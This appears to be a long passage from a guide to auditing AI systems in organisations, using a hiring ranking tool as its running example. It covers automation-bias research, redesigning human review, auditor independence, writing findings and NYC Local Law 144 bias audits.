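| Risk | A change to the model pushes suitable applicants below the interview cut-off |
| Owner | The manager of the recruitment systems team, with a named deputy |
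| Trigger | The start of each quarter, and every update notice from the vendor |
| Threshold | More than 6 of the 300 fixed applications (2%) cross the cut-off |
| Action | The owner suspends the tool within one working day, and recruiters work without rankings until IT finds the cause |
| Record | Date, model version, result, and who decided what |
| Test | Feed in altered scores that move 7 applications across the cut-off, and time the suspension |

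The trigger starts the check, and the threshold determines whether anyone has to act on the result. Organisations often leave out the threshold, perhaps because agreeing on one means admitting how much error they will accept. Here, management has accepted that up to six applications in 300 may get a different outcome without anyone stopping the tool. That is a decision about residual risk, so it belongs to management, not to the auditor or the programmer who sets up the alarm.

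Writing the test along with the rest of the safeguard tends to expose practical problems, because somebody has to think through what would happen when the safeguard is needed. For example, the manager might have to ask a director who is on holiday before suspending the tool.

### When reviewers miss an AI system's errors

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt the employer's assumption that a recruiter who looks at a bad ranking will notice it. In the study, 528 people in the United States picked three of five applicants to interview for each job, with four minutes per job. Four of the five applicants were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other group. Without AI advice, participants favoured neither group. When a simulated AI system recommended only one group for a well-paid job, participants favoured that group about 90%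 of the time. Even people who rated the advice as poor shifted towards it in some conditions, and previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

Since the four main applicants were equally good, participants who followed the advice weren't choosing worse people. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reviewers let bias through than that they overlook plain mistakes. A medical experiment gives stronger evidence about plain mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

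Reviewers can also fail when they disagree with the AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, had 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Germany and Italy choose between pairs of applicants. The professionals did not follow the AI advice much, although most would have earned more by following it fully. They were as likely to follow a system that used sex and nationality as one that ignored both. They overrode the advice partly to suit their own preferences. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from this that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. For the employer's auditor, the findings also mean that frequent overrides do not prove that review is working well.

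The best evidence for human review comes from recruiters doing their normal work. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. They divided women's selection rate by men's, so 1 means parity. Automatically contacting the AI system's top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.699. Among the recommended candidates whom recruiters chose to contact, the ratio was 0.791. It rose to 0.854 when recruiters added candidates from their own searches, compared with 0.813 in jobs where they ignored the recommendations. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, so the jobs may have differed in other ways. They also couldn't see candidates' names, photos or sex, and the ratios don't measure whether they contacted the right people.

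Other research suggests that the setting explains much of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did a task from their own field. Other studies of experts working in their own field did find the bias, but it was much weaker. Many of the remaining studies used online workers with little reason to be careful. A recruiter with 225 rejections to review in a fortnight is an expert doing her own job, but she may have as much reason to hurry as an online worker.

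People may also correct an AI system's errors less often when a correction takes extra work, as they did in a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An auditor cannot rely on what reviewers say about their trust in a system either. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

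### Rebuilding the recruiters' review

Suppose a recruiter at the employer now sees the tool's low ranking first and can confirm the rejection with one click, but has to fill in a form to overrule it. There is no limit on how many applications she handles in a day. Almost every detail of this process makes it easier to agree with the tool than to disagree.

The most direct change is to hide the ranking until the recruiter has made a provisional decision. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI advice, although people liked and trusted such designs less, so the employer should expect complaints. The employer also has to mix some highly ranked applications into the queue, because recruiters who receive only low-ranked ones know the ranking without seeing it.

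Next, the recruiter records a reason for each rejection, naming the requirement that the applicant doesn't meet and the part of the CV that shows it. If the form only had a free text box, recruiters would soon start pasting in the same phrases. Overruling the tool should take the same effort as agreeing with it, so the form is equally long either way. The program keeps the provisional decision, the ranking and the final decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping equivalent records for doctors, because they show how often people abandon a correct decision after seeing the AI result, as well as how often the AI result corrects them.

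A limit on caseload protects the time for this work. At ten minutes each, 24 reviews take four hours, about as much as a recruiter can spare in a day. The busy fortnight brings 13,500 rejections, and 60 recruiters reviewing 24 a day for ten working days can handle 14,400. That is enough only if almost everyone is at work. With four recruiters away, capacity falls to 13,440 and some applicants have to wait. The specification must therefore state that rejections wait when the limit is reached, because otherwise a manager will lift the limit during the busy fortnight, when it is most needed.

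The employer also takes over the auditor's test with planted applications and runs it all year. Airports similarly project pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real bags and then tell the screeners how they did, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. This measures the screeners' performance and makes threats seem less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that students searching for rare letters on a screen caught more of them when extra examples were planted. The benefit depended mainly on how closely the planted letters matched the real targets. So if every planted applicant has a career break, recruiters may get better at spotting applicants ranked unfairly for career breaks, but no better at spotting those whose foreign degrees the tool undervalues.

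If one case in 50 is a plant, the recruiters see about 540 plants a year, or nine each, and these take 90 working hours in total. Nine is too few to judge one person, because someone who catches six of nine has a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 93%, so the employer should set its threshold for the whole team. The result will probably overstate how well the recruiters normally do, since Pistillo and colleagues note that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

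The last addition is an alarm for reviewers who almost never disagree with the tool. To set the threshold, HR needs to know how much disagreement to expect. Suppose two experienced recruiters re-read 200 random rejections without seeing the rankings and would have interviewed six of the applicants, or 3%. If a recruiter would normally overrule 3% of rejections, the chance that she overrules none of 100 is 0.97^100, or about 5%. An alarm set at zero overrides in 100 rejections would therefore flag about three of the 60 recruiters by chance alone, so HR should respond by talking to the recruiter and rechecking some of her cases, not by sending a warning letter. Chance is much less likely to explain a very low total for the whole team. In a month with 2,250 rejections, HR would expect about 67 overrides, and fewer than 22 would almost certainly mean that something had changed.

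Recruiters could silence this alarm by overruling a few rankings at random. HR should therefore check who benefits from overrides, particularly given Gaudeul and colleagues' results. It should also write down when recruiters ought to overrule the tool. The professionals in that study asked for such guidance.

None of this will help if recruiters lose out by using it. A bonus for the number of applications processed, for example, gives them a financial reason to agree with the tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that staff with throughput targets must be able to override a system without harming their careers, and that training should include cases where the system is known to be wrong.

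### Testing the design and the operation separately

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct evaluation. The employer's new review raises different questions about its design than about its operation.

| Part of the review | Would it work as designed? | Did it work over the period? |
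|---|---|---|
| Recorded reasons | Could someone write an acceptable reason without reading the CV? | In a sample, do the reasons match the CVs? |
| Caseload limit | Is there enough capacity in the busiest fortnight? | Did anyone exceed 24 a day, and who allowed it? |
| Planted cases | Do they resemble mistakes that the tool really makes? | How many did recruiters catch, and how many in the busy fortnight? |
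| Disagreement alarm | Would it sound if recruiters approved everything? | Who followed up each alarm, and how soon? |

The old review failed in both operation and design. Recruiters skipped some reviews, but even a recruiter who followed the policy exactly could easily have confirmed a bad ranking, because the policy gave her no reason to doubt it. Management needs to tell the two failures apart, because reminders might get recruiters to open more applications but would not make them better at noticing a bad ranking.

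Any test of how the new review operates has to cover the busy fortnight. If the review starts in September and graduate recruitment closes in November, a clean result in October is weak evidence that the review works when it is busiest.

### Why the designer should not be the judge

Job descriptions for AI auditors often ask for someone who can design controls as well as test them. Suppose the auditor had chosen the limit of 24 herself and found, a year later, that recruiters met it but still caught only half the planted cases. The limit may be too high, or the whole approach may be wrong, and either way she would have to write to the board that her own idea failed. She may lack a critical perspective on her own work, a danger that the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) call self-review bias.

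The standards nevertheless allow auditors to advise. The Institute of Internal Auditors defines advisory services as advice given without providing assurance or taking on management responsibilities. What follows depends on how far the auditor went:

- If she was responsible for an activity in the previous 12 months, the standards presume that she can't give objective assurance on it.
- If the audit team only advised on it, no fixed waiting period applies. The chief audit executive must confirm that the advice doesn't impair objectivity, and must staff the later audit accordingly.
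- If the chief audit executive is responsible for the activity, someone independent from outside internal audit must oversee the assurance work.
- If an auditor's objectivity is impaired, or merely appears so, she must disclose it promptly. When this comes to light after an audit has ended, the chief audit executive must take it up with the managers concerned, the board and others affected.

The IIA's examples of why a chief audit executive might take on duties outside auditing will be familiar to a company new to AI. A new legal requirement may create an immediate need for controls, the chief audit executive may have the most suitable expertise, or the organisation may be too small for a separate compliance function. If the duties are continuing, the audit charter must record them and their safeguards, and the board needs another source of assurance for those areas. If the duties are temporary,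 an independent third party provides that assurance while they last and for 12 months afterwards. The IIA adds that 12 months may be too short if people still doubt the auditor's independence.

SFIA, the skills body, is stricter. In its *AI Assurance / AI Governance Role Archetypes*, the independent auditor "does not design, implement or operate AI systems or governance frameworks". Engineers build controls into systems, and governance specialists define what the controls must achieve. The auditor evaluates both and may make recommendations. SFIA calls this separation "not optional" because it prevents people from giving assurance on their own work. But it also says that its archetypes are not job descriptions and that organisations can scale them to their size and risk. SFIA is describing a single role, whereas the IIA's rules cover people or teams that have had more than one.

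Neither gives a precise point at which a recommendation turns into a design. For the caseload limit, a reasonable reading would be:

| What the auditor does | Who should test the limit later |
|---|---|
| Reports that eight of the nine missing reviews fell in the busy fortnight | She can |
| Recommends that management limit each recruiter's caseload | She can |
| Points out that HR's draft limit of 60 a day would take ten hours | A colleague if possible, otherwise she discloses her advice |
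| Writes the specification, including the figure of 24 | Another auditor |
| Approves the limit or runs the alarm | Another auditor for at least 12 months, or an outsider if it was the chief audit executive |

### Early advice or a clean verdict

The case for early advice is that a gap is easier to fix early and affects fewer people. Suppose the employer is about to renew the contract for its HR program, and the auditor notices that the program can't store a reason for a rejection. Fixing this before the renewal takes one more line in the contract. If she stays silent to protect her independence and reports the gap at next year's audit, recruiters may reject another 27,000 people without recording why, and her silence would be hard to justify to them. She can also draw on her experience of seeing controls fail in other departments, which the head of recruitment doesn't have.

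Those who favour separation worry more about blind spots than dishonesty. An auditor who designed the planted cases around career breaks will probably test whether recruiters catch career breaks. If she didn't think of foreign degrees when she wrote the specification, she may not think of them when she audits it. Her involvement also gives managers an easy defence, because when she reports that the limit was too high, the head of recruitment can answer that the number was hers. The board sees only the report, so it cannot tell how hard she looked.

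These arguments apply to different kinds of help. Early advice is most valuable when the auditor points out something missing, such as the field for reasons, and doing so does little to compromise her independence. It is least valuable when she chooses the details, because HR can usually do that itself, and she would later have to judge her own choices. An auditor can therefore say early and plainly what a control must achieve and where a draft falls short, but she should be reluctant to write the draft herself.

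### The usual remedies, and small organisations

The most common remedy is to make management responsible for the decision. The auditor sets out options, the head of recruitment picks one, and he signs a note recording the choice and the remaining risk. This works if he makes the choice himself, but his signature changes very little if he copies the auditor's proposal word for word. One way to check is to ask him why the limit is 24 and not 40, because if he can't answer, the auditor designed the control.

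Having a different auditor test the control is a better way to catch blind spots, because a second person brings different assumptions. This safeguard is weaker than it looks when both auditors work in a team of three and report to the same chief audit executive, who may have approved the advice. The second auditor may also hesitate to write that a close colleague was wrong.

A 12-month waiting period helps with an auditor's recent loyalties, but it doesn't replace a second auditor. The first auditor will still have designed the control when the wait ends, and somebody else has to test it in the meantime. A year is a long time for AI, and during it the vendor may update the ranking tool several times and the new review will go through its first busy fortnight.

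At an employer of 8,000 people, the only other auditor available may be an IT auditor who has never examined an AI system. She can still do much of the work if the tests call for little judgement. She doesn't need to know machine learning to count how many planted cases recruiters caught, or how often anyone exceeded 24 reviews a day. She would need that knowledge to decide whether the planted cases resemble the tool's real mistakes, so the employer could hire an outside specialist for a few days to judge this and report to the board. An outside firm that also sells control design has the same conflict, and it earns fees from the design work.

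A company of 60 people may not be able to afford a second auditor or a contractor for all its internal audit work. With a small budget, it can still pay an outsider to check the one control whose failure would do the most harm, and let the person who runs its AI tools check the rest. She should report those checks as a self-assessment and say which of the controls she designed.

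## Writing findings and advising executives

The auditor's evidence about the missing reviews will change how recruiters work only if the head of recruitment, or someone above him, acts on it. He will probably read two pages rather than her working papers. She therefore has to write the result so that he can't agree with it and then do nothing.

### The parts of a finding

A finding usually has four parts. *Audit Findings*, a Graduate School USA training text for government auditors, calls them criteria, condition, cause and effect. The condition is what the organisation is doing, the cause is why that falls short of the criteria, and the effect is what the gap has led to or could lead to. The Institute of Internal Auditors also expects auditors to rate how serious the gap is. The auditor then recommends a change, asks management for a plan, or works one out with management.

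Finding the cause often takes the most work. The IIA suggests repeatedly asking why the gap exists, and also asking managers, who may understand the reasons better than the auditor does. Recruiters skipped reviews because they ran out of time in the busy fortnight. They ran out of time because nobody had limited how many rejections each of them handled in a day. There was no limit because the policy's author assumed that applications arrive evenly through the year. An auditor who stopped at "recruiters skipped reviews" would recommend a reminder, which wouldn't give recruiters any more time for reviews in the busy fortnight.

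Graduate School USA distinguishes these findings from impact findings, which concern the results a programme has caused. Whether the ranking tool has made hiring fairer is an impact question. To answer it, the auditor would have to compare hiring with and without the tool, so she should leave it out of a finding about missing reviews.

### A complete finding and a vague one

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
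| Title | Recruiters do not review every rejection |
| Criteria | The hiring policy requires a recruiter to review every rejection before the applicant hears of it. Management tolerates a failure rate of up to 5%. |
| Condition | Of 60 rejections drawn at random from the past 12 months, 9 (15%) show no sign of a real review. The 95% interval is about 7% to 27%. Eight of the 9 date from the fortnight after graduate recruitment closed. |
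| Cause | That fortnight brings half the year's rejections, or 37.5 hours of reviews per recruiter on top of other work. Nobody limits caseloads or searches the log for missing reviews. |
| Effect | Recruiters probably rejected between 1,900 and 7,200 people last year without a real review. In a separate test, the tool ranked 25% of suitable women and 10% of suitable men too low, so skipped reviews may harm women more. The employer may also be breaching the GDPR's limits on automated decisions. |
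| Recommendation | Ensure that every rejection gets a real review, including in the busiest fortnight, and check this monthly. |
| Severity | High |
| Owner | Head of recruitment |
| Deadline | 30 September, before graduate recruitment closes in November |
| Management's response | Accepted. HR will limit each recruiter to 24 reviews a day and hold back any rejections above the limit. |

The recommendation states the result that management has to achieve and leaves the figure of 24 to HR.

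Now suppose she had written this instead:

> Human oversight of the recruitment tool could be strengthened. Management should consider enhancing its review processes where appropriate.

The head of recruitment could accept this the same afternoon. He could then hold one meeting about new processes and decide that none is appropriate, or email the 60 recruiters a reminder and report the action as complete. A year later, the auditor would have no earlier figure for comparison, no deadline to check and nobody who had committed to anything. The chief executive would have read about a possible improvement but would not know that recruiters may have skipped thousands of reviews.

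Auditors sometimes write like this because they have little evidence. A smaller, precise claim is better, for example that 9 sampled rejections lack a review and that the auditor does not know why.

### Severity ratings and the overall opinion

The IIA requires auditors to prioritise findings by significance, which depends on how likely the harm is and how large it would be. The chief audit executive sets the method, so that "high" means the same in every audit. The employer's scale might look like this:

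| Rating | Meaning | Example | Time to act | Who hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Serious harm is happening or could start any day | The chatbot shows customers other people's orders | Restrict it at once | The chief executive, the same day |
| High | A main safeguard has failed | Recruiters skip reviews | Before the next busy fortnight | The audit committee, at its next meeting |
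| Medium | A supporting safeguard is weak | IT retested the tool a month late after an update | Six months | The senior manager responsible |
| Low | A record is incomplete | Two training dates are missing | A year | The head of department |

A finding's rating depends heavily on whose harm counts. An unfair rejection costs the employer very little, because someone else usually fills the job. Thousands of skipped reviews could therefore be rated "low" on a scale that measures impact only in the employer's money. The IIA lists harm to employees and other stakeholders among the possible results of taking too much risk, so the auditor has good grounds for counting harm to applicants. She should agree with the audit committee on whose harm counts before she has any findings to rate. Managers who accept every fact in a finding may still contest its rating, since a "high" goes to the committee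 and a "medium" doesn't.

The overall opinion is the auditor's judgement of all the findings together. The IIA's example ratings are "satisfactory", "partially satisfactory", "needs improvement" and "unsatisfactory". The IIA also requires auditors to acknowledge what works. Suppose the quarterly comparisons by group, the vendor's change notices and the recruiters' training all passed, but the fourth control failed. That control is meant to catch the tool's mistakes before they reach applicants, so "unsatisfactory" is a fair opinion on the hiring process despite the three passes. The opinion doesn't cover the employer's other 39 systems.

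### Response, follow-up and closure

Management may dispute the facts, the cause or the remedy. The IIA requires an agreed method for both sides to give their reasons, and allows each to attach a formal statement to the report. If the head of recruitment has already started to fix the problem, the report must mention that work.

Sometimes management is right. Suppose that after the report goes out, a manager finds that another program holds proper reviews for three of the nine rejections. The estimated failure rate falls to 6 of 60, or 10%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 21%. That interval includes the 5% tolerance, so the auditor can no longer conclude that the failure rate exceeded it. The chief audit executive must promptly send the correction to everyone who received the original report.

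Once management has agreed to act, the auditor enters the action in a tracking system and asks about progress. The IIA expects her to check more thoroughly when the finding is more important. For a missing training date, she can look at the new record. For the skipped reviews, she should keep the finding open after HR announces that the limit is in place, and record the action as "in place, not yet tested" until the busy fortnight in November.

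She then draws a new random sample from the busy fortnight. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of rejections lacked a review, she needs a sample of 59 if none lacks one, 93 if one does, and 124 if two do. She has to choose the sample size before she looks, because if she kept adding rejections until the result was good enough, she would pass a failing control too often.

If management misses the deadline, the auditor obtains an explanation and takes the matter to the chief audit executive. According to the IIA, managers who leave a problem alone for long enough may in effect have accepted the risk.

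### What each reader of the report can decide

The chief audit executive approves the report and decides who receives it. The IIA allows different versions for different readers. The head of recruitment needs the 9 cases and their dates, while the chief executive needs the conclusion, the estimate of people affected and the decisions that are hers to make.

| Decision | What it means for the ranking tool | Who can usually make it |
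|---|---|---|
| Fix | Keep using the tool and repair the review by 30 September | Head of recruitment |
| Restrict | Hide the rankings from recruiters in the busy fortnight | Head of HR |
| Delay | Postpone introducing the tool in another country until the review passes a test | Chief executive |
| Withdraw | Stop using the tool and read all 30,000 applications unranked | Chief executive |
| Accept the risk | Carry on as before and sign a statement of the reasons | The executive who owns the risk, within the limits the board has set |

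The audit committee is a group of board members who oversee the accounts and the auditors. It can question the head of recruitment, ask for an earlier follow-up or suggest that the board pay for outside testing, but it does not normally run any department. The full board can instruct the chief executive to restrict or withdraw the tool, and can change how much risk the employer is willing to take.

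Executives can legitimately accept a risk, and putting the decision in writing makes it harder to do so carelessly. The IIA recommends recording the risk, why it is a concern, management's reason for not acting, who accepted it and the date of the discussion. Adding an expiry date makes sense, because an acceptance signed for one version of the tool could otherwise cover every later version. A signature cannot make an unlawful practice lawful, so executives can no longer choose to accept the risk if the legal department concludes that unreviewed rejections breach the GDPR.

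### Advising before a decision

The IIA's standards expect the chief audit executive to report themes from several audits as well as individual results. If managers also skip reviews in the warehouse and in customer service, the employer may have a wider problem with relying on human checks. Directors may not expect this finding. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covered about 600 directors of US public companies. Of these, 69% put cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property among their three main AI concerns, but only 35% chose overreliance on AI outputs that weakens human judgement.

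A useful briefing deals with the organisation's own systems. Ivan Houlihan of Ireland's inward investment agency argues in an opinion piece, *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, that boards need evidence that management can detect and contain failures. For the ranking tool, the auditor could report how long a manager took to suspend it in a rehearsal. Directors can act on a finding that this took six working days, against a target of one, more easily than on a general talk about AI risk.

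Leaders also need to say how much risk they will take. Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, recommends in *AI governance auditing explained* (2026) that the board or audit committee approve an AI policy stating the organisation's risk appetite, meaning the amount and kind of risk it will accept in pursuit of its goals. An auditor cannot test a statement such as "We have a low appetite for AI risk". She can help by asking the directors about specific cases, such as whether they would keep using a tool that ranked a quarter of suitable women too low. Their answers might lead to a rule that management suspends any hiring tool whose error rates for men and women differ by more than a figure the board must choose itself, such as five percentage points.

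The same approach works before a launch. Suppose the employer wants its refund agent to start on 1 December and expects 20,000 requests by the end of January. In tests, the agent handled 6 of 1,000 requests wrongly, which suggests about 120 wrong refunds, with a 95% interval of about 44 to 260. Staff need five minutes to handle a request themselves and one minute to approve a refund the agent proposes.

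| Option | Staff time | Wrong refunds by the agent | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch for everyone | Very little | About 120 | How many customers will try to trick the agent |
| Launch with a person approving every refund | 333 hours | About 60, if reviewers miss half | Whether reviewers keep reading when they are busy |
| Launch for one request in ten | 1,500 hours | About 12 | Whether rare failures will show up in so few cases |
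| Delay until February | 1,667 hours | None | Whether the agent will be any better by then |

The table still doesn't compare the agent with staff. If staff get 0.5% of refunds wrong, delaying the launch would prevent about 120 errors by the agent, but staff would make about 100 instead. Fraud would then be the main reason to delay, and the executives should ask for more fraud tests before they choose. The auditor can check the chatbot team's figures and point out which options exceed the board's limits.

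### When an executive rejects a serious finding

Suppose the head of HR rejects the finding on the recruiters' reviews. She argues that a daily limit would delay thousands of rejections in November, and that the policy was never meant to require a full review of hopeless applications. The chief audit executive first discusses this with her. The head of HR may have a better plan, such as borrowing trained reviewers from other departments, and the IIA accepts an alternative that works at least as well. She could also propose a weaker policy. If the employer openly adopts it, the auditor tests against the new policy, but the law and the employer's promises to applicants still apply.

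If they can't agree, the chief audit executive takes the matter to senior management, and then to the board if it remains unresolved and the risk exceeds the organisation's stated tolerance. Here, the estimated failure rate is 15% against a tolerance of 5%. The chief audit executive can meet the board in a private session, and should bring the evidence, the head of HR's reasons in her own words and a record of earlier discussions. Under the IIA's standards, the board then decides how to deal with management, and the chief audit executive is not responsible for resolving the risk.

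If the board sides with the head of HR, the auditor records the decision and keeps testing, unless she believes the employer is breaking the law and considers telling a regulator. Audit reports are confidential, and the IIA requires the chief audit executive to consult lawyers or senior managers, as needed, before releasing one outside the organisation, unless the law provides otherwise. An auditor considering reporting to a regulator on her own should find her own lawyer, since the company's lawyers act for the company.

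In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects workers who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, including data protection and product safety, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. The worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. She can go to the responsible authority without reporting internally first. If her employer then dismisses her and she challenges the dismissal as retaliation, the employer has to prove that it had other, justified reasons. If she goes to the press, the directive protects her mainly when earlier reports led to no appropriate action, the public faces imminent danger, or an official report would be likely to lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

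Protection also depends on what the auditor reports. Sex discrimination in hiring is not among the directive's listed fields, although some countries' laws go further. A report to the data protection authority about automated rejections may therefore be better protected than a complaint about unfair rankings. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and federal discrimination law forbids retaliation against people who oppose discrimination. An auditor who reports a system that is dangerous but breaks no law may have no protection under either.

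### How boards oversee AI

Boards now spend more time on AI, but many lack regular information about it. NACD, an association of US company directors, found that more than 62% of respondents set aside time for the full board to discuss AI (NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025)). Among the 146 respondents covered by a table from the same survey in NACD's *Governance Research*, about 27% had written AI oversight into committee charters, 23% had audited where the company uses AI, and only 6% had set metrics for management's reports. Without such metrics, directors may see measurements of an AI system only in an audit report.

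NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026), with 192 respondents, still describes gaps between how boards discuss risk and the information they need. In the PwC survey, 71% of directors also said their boards needed stronger AI skills. Yet only 27% called specialised expertise very important in the next director they recruit, compared with 81% for fit with the board's culture.

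Most directors do not discuss AI at every board meeting. *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), from the consulting firm Protiviti, draws on 772 board members and executives worldwide. Protiviti also reports that organisations whose boards regularly discuss AI get higher returns from it. The higher returns could instead be the cause, because a company that earns a lot from AI has more reason to discuss it.

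The auditor also has to know which committee to address. Nearly half of the boards of the 100 largest US companies have given AI oversight to a specific committee, according to Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026). This is often an existing committee, such as the audit committee. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* reports that only 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee. Wolters Kluwer sees a case for a separate AI committee because AI risks change quickly and affect every department. But such a committee could separate AI from the rest of the company's risks, and few boards have enough experts to fill it. For an employer with 40 AI systems, most of them purchased, the audit committee is probably enough if its charter mentions AI.

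### How often anyone tests the policies or carries out the recommendations

*EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) covers 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars. 98% said their company had a formal AI policy, but 26% said it could not detect unauthorised AI agents in its own systems. Among companies testing or using agents, 47% said someone had bypassed governance to meet a deadline. Among companies that put AI systems through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and the reviews changed some decisions about deployment. The accounting firm EY ran the survey and sells such reviews, and companies may choose to review the systems they already doubt. But 92% is high enough to suggest that companies with untested policies usually have problems they haven't found.

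Smaller companies often have no policy to test. *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't* (Saxton, 2026) reports on UK government research based on 3,503 telephone interviews with businesses of five or more employees. The share using AI doubled in a year to 32%, and 81% of those users checked its outputs, down from 84%. In separate in-depth interviews, most of the businesses had no documented AI policy. Checking outputs is easier than testing a policy. A recruiter can correct one bad ranking without anyone learning how often recruiters skip the check. Klokner reports that far fewer organisations test whether their AI policy works than have one, but gives no figure.

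There are few figures on whether companies carry out the recommendations of AI audits. The closest long record comes from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies on all kinds of subjects. Its checks in the decade to 2024 found that agencies had implemented roughly 70% to 80% of its recommendations after four years. Its reports are mostly public, and Congress can question an agency that ignores one. A company faces less outside pressure over an internal report, so its rate could well be lower.

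The employer can calculate its own completion rate from the tracking system. The IIA suggests the share of completed actions as one measure of an audit team's performance, while noting that management is responsible for completing them. An auditor whose bonus depended on that share would have a reason to recommend actions that are easy to complete. The audit committee would learn more from a list of overdue high-rated findings with each owner's name.

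## What New York City's bias audit law shows about the work

Companies seldom publish their internal audit reports, so outsiders have had little chance to check how well AI audits work. New York City's Local Law 144 has given them one since July 2023 by requiring employers that use certain hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and to publish the results. The city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial AI systems.

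### Which hiring tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank or classify people, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets the second condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by a person or supported by other evidence.

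Two employers can therefore use the same tool and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. If the employer of 8,000 people opened a New York office, it might conclude that the law doesn't cover its ranking tool, because a recruiter reviews every rejection and gives the CV more weight than the ranking. But recruiters who skip the review rely on the ranking alone, and the auditor found no sign of a real review in 15% of the rejections she sampled. The employer could exempt itself by mistake, and a rejected applicant would have no way of knowing.

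The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) allows an employer to use a covered tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and keep it there for at least six months after last using the tool (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, 2023). The employer must also tell New York applicants that it uses the tool and which qualifications the tool assesses. Applicants can ask for a different process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

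### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A selection rate is the share of a group that the tool moves forward to the next stage. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest. Suppose the ranking tool chooses applicants for interview at the New York office:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
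| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 63 | 21% | 0.70 |

The ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.70, so the tool selected women 70% as often as men. If a tool produces scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. She calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

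US employers usually compare such ratios with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal guidelines. The guidelines generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 0.80, the tool would have had to select 72 of the women (24%), nine more than it did. An employer whose tool falls below 0.80 may still be able to justify it as relevant to the job, and a tool may be discriminatory even if its ratio is higher.

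The rule also ignores sample size. If a tool selects 12 of 40 men and 6 of 30 women, the ratio is 0.67, which looks worse than the 0.70 for the 700 applicants above. Chance could easily explain the gap in this smaller sample, but probably not the gap among the 700.

New York City's law uses the impact ratio but sets no pass mark, so the employer can publish its ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool. However, other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant's lawyer can see the published ratio.

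### What the calculation leaves out

The impact ratio compares the share of each group that a tool selects, but it doesn't measure whether the tool selects the right people. A tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 in a large sample but be useless for hiring. A low ratio could also reflect a real difference in how many applicants from each group hold a qualification that the job requires. Testing whether the ranking tool missed suitable women more often than suitable men helps address this problem, but the law doesn't require such a test.

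The law also does not require results by age or disability. The ranking tool could put every applicant over 60 at the bottom of the list and still have good ratios for sex and ethnicity.

Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. At 30,000 applications a year, this could exclude a group with almost 600 applicants. The exception exists because ratios based on few people are erratic, but the groups it removes from the results are mostly indigenous.

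*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) documents further problems with the published audits. The team, from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports.

**Missing demographic data.** In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown. The law requires the auditor to state how many such people there are and leaves them out of the ratios. Suppose another 100 applicants to the New York office did not state their sex. If all of them were women, the selection rate for women would lie between these limits:

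63/(300 + 100) ≈ 16% and (63 + 100)/(300 + 100) ≈ 41%

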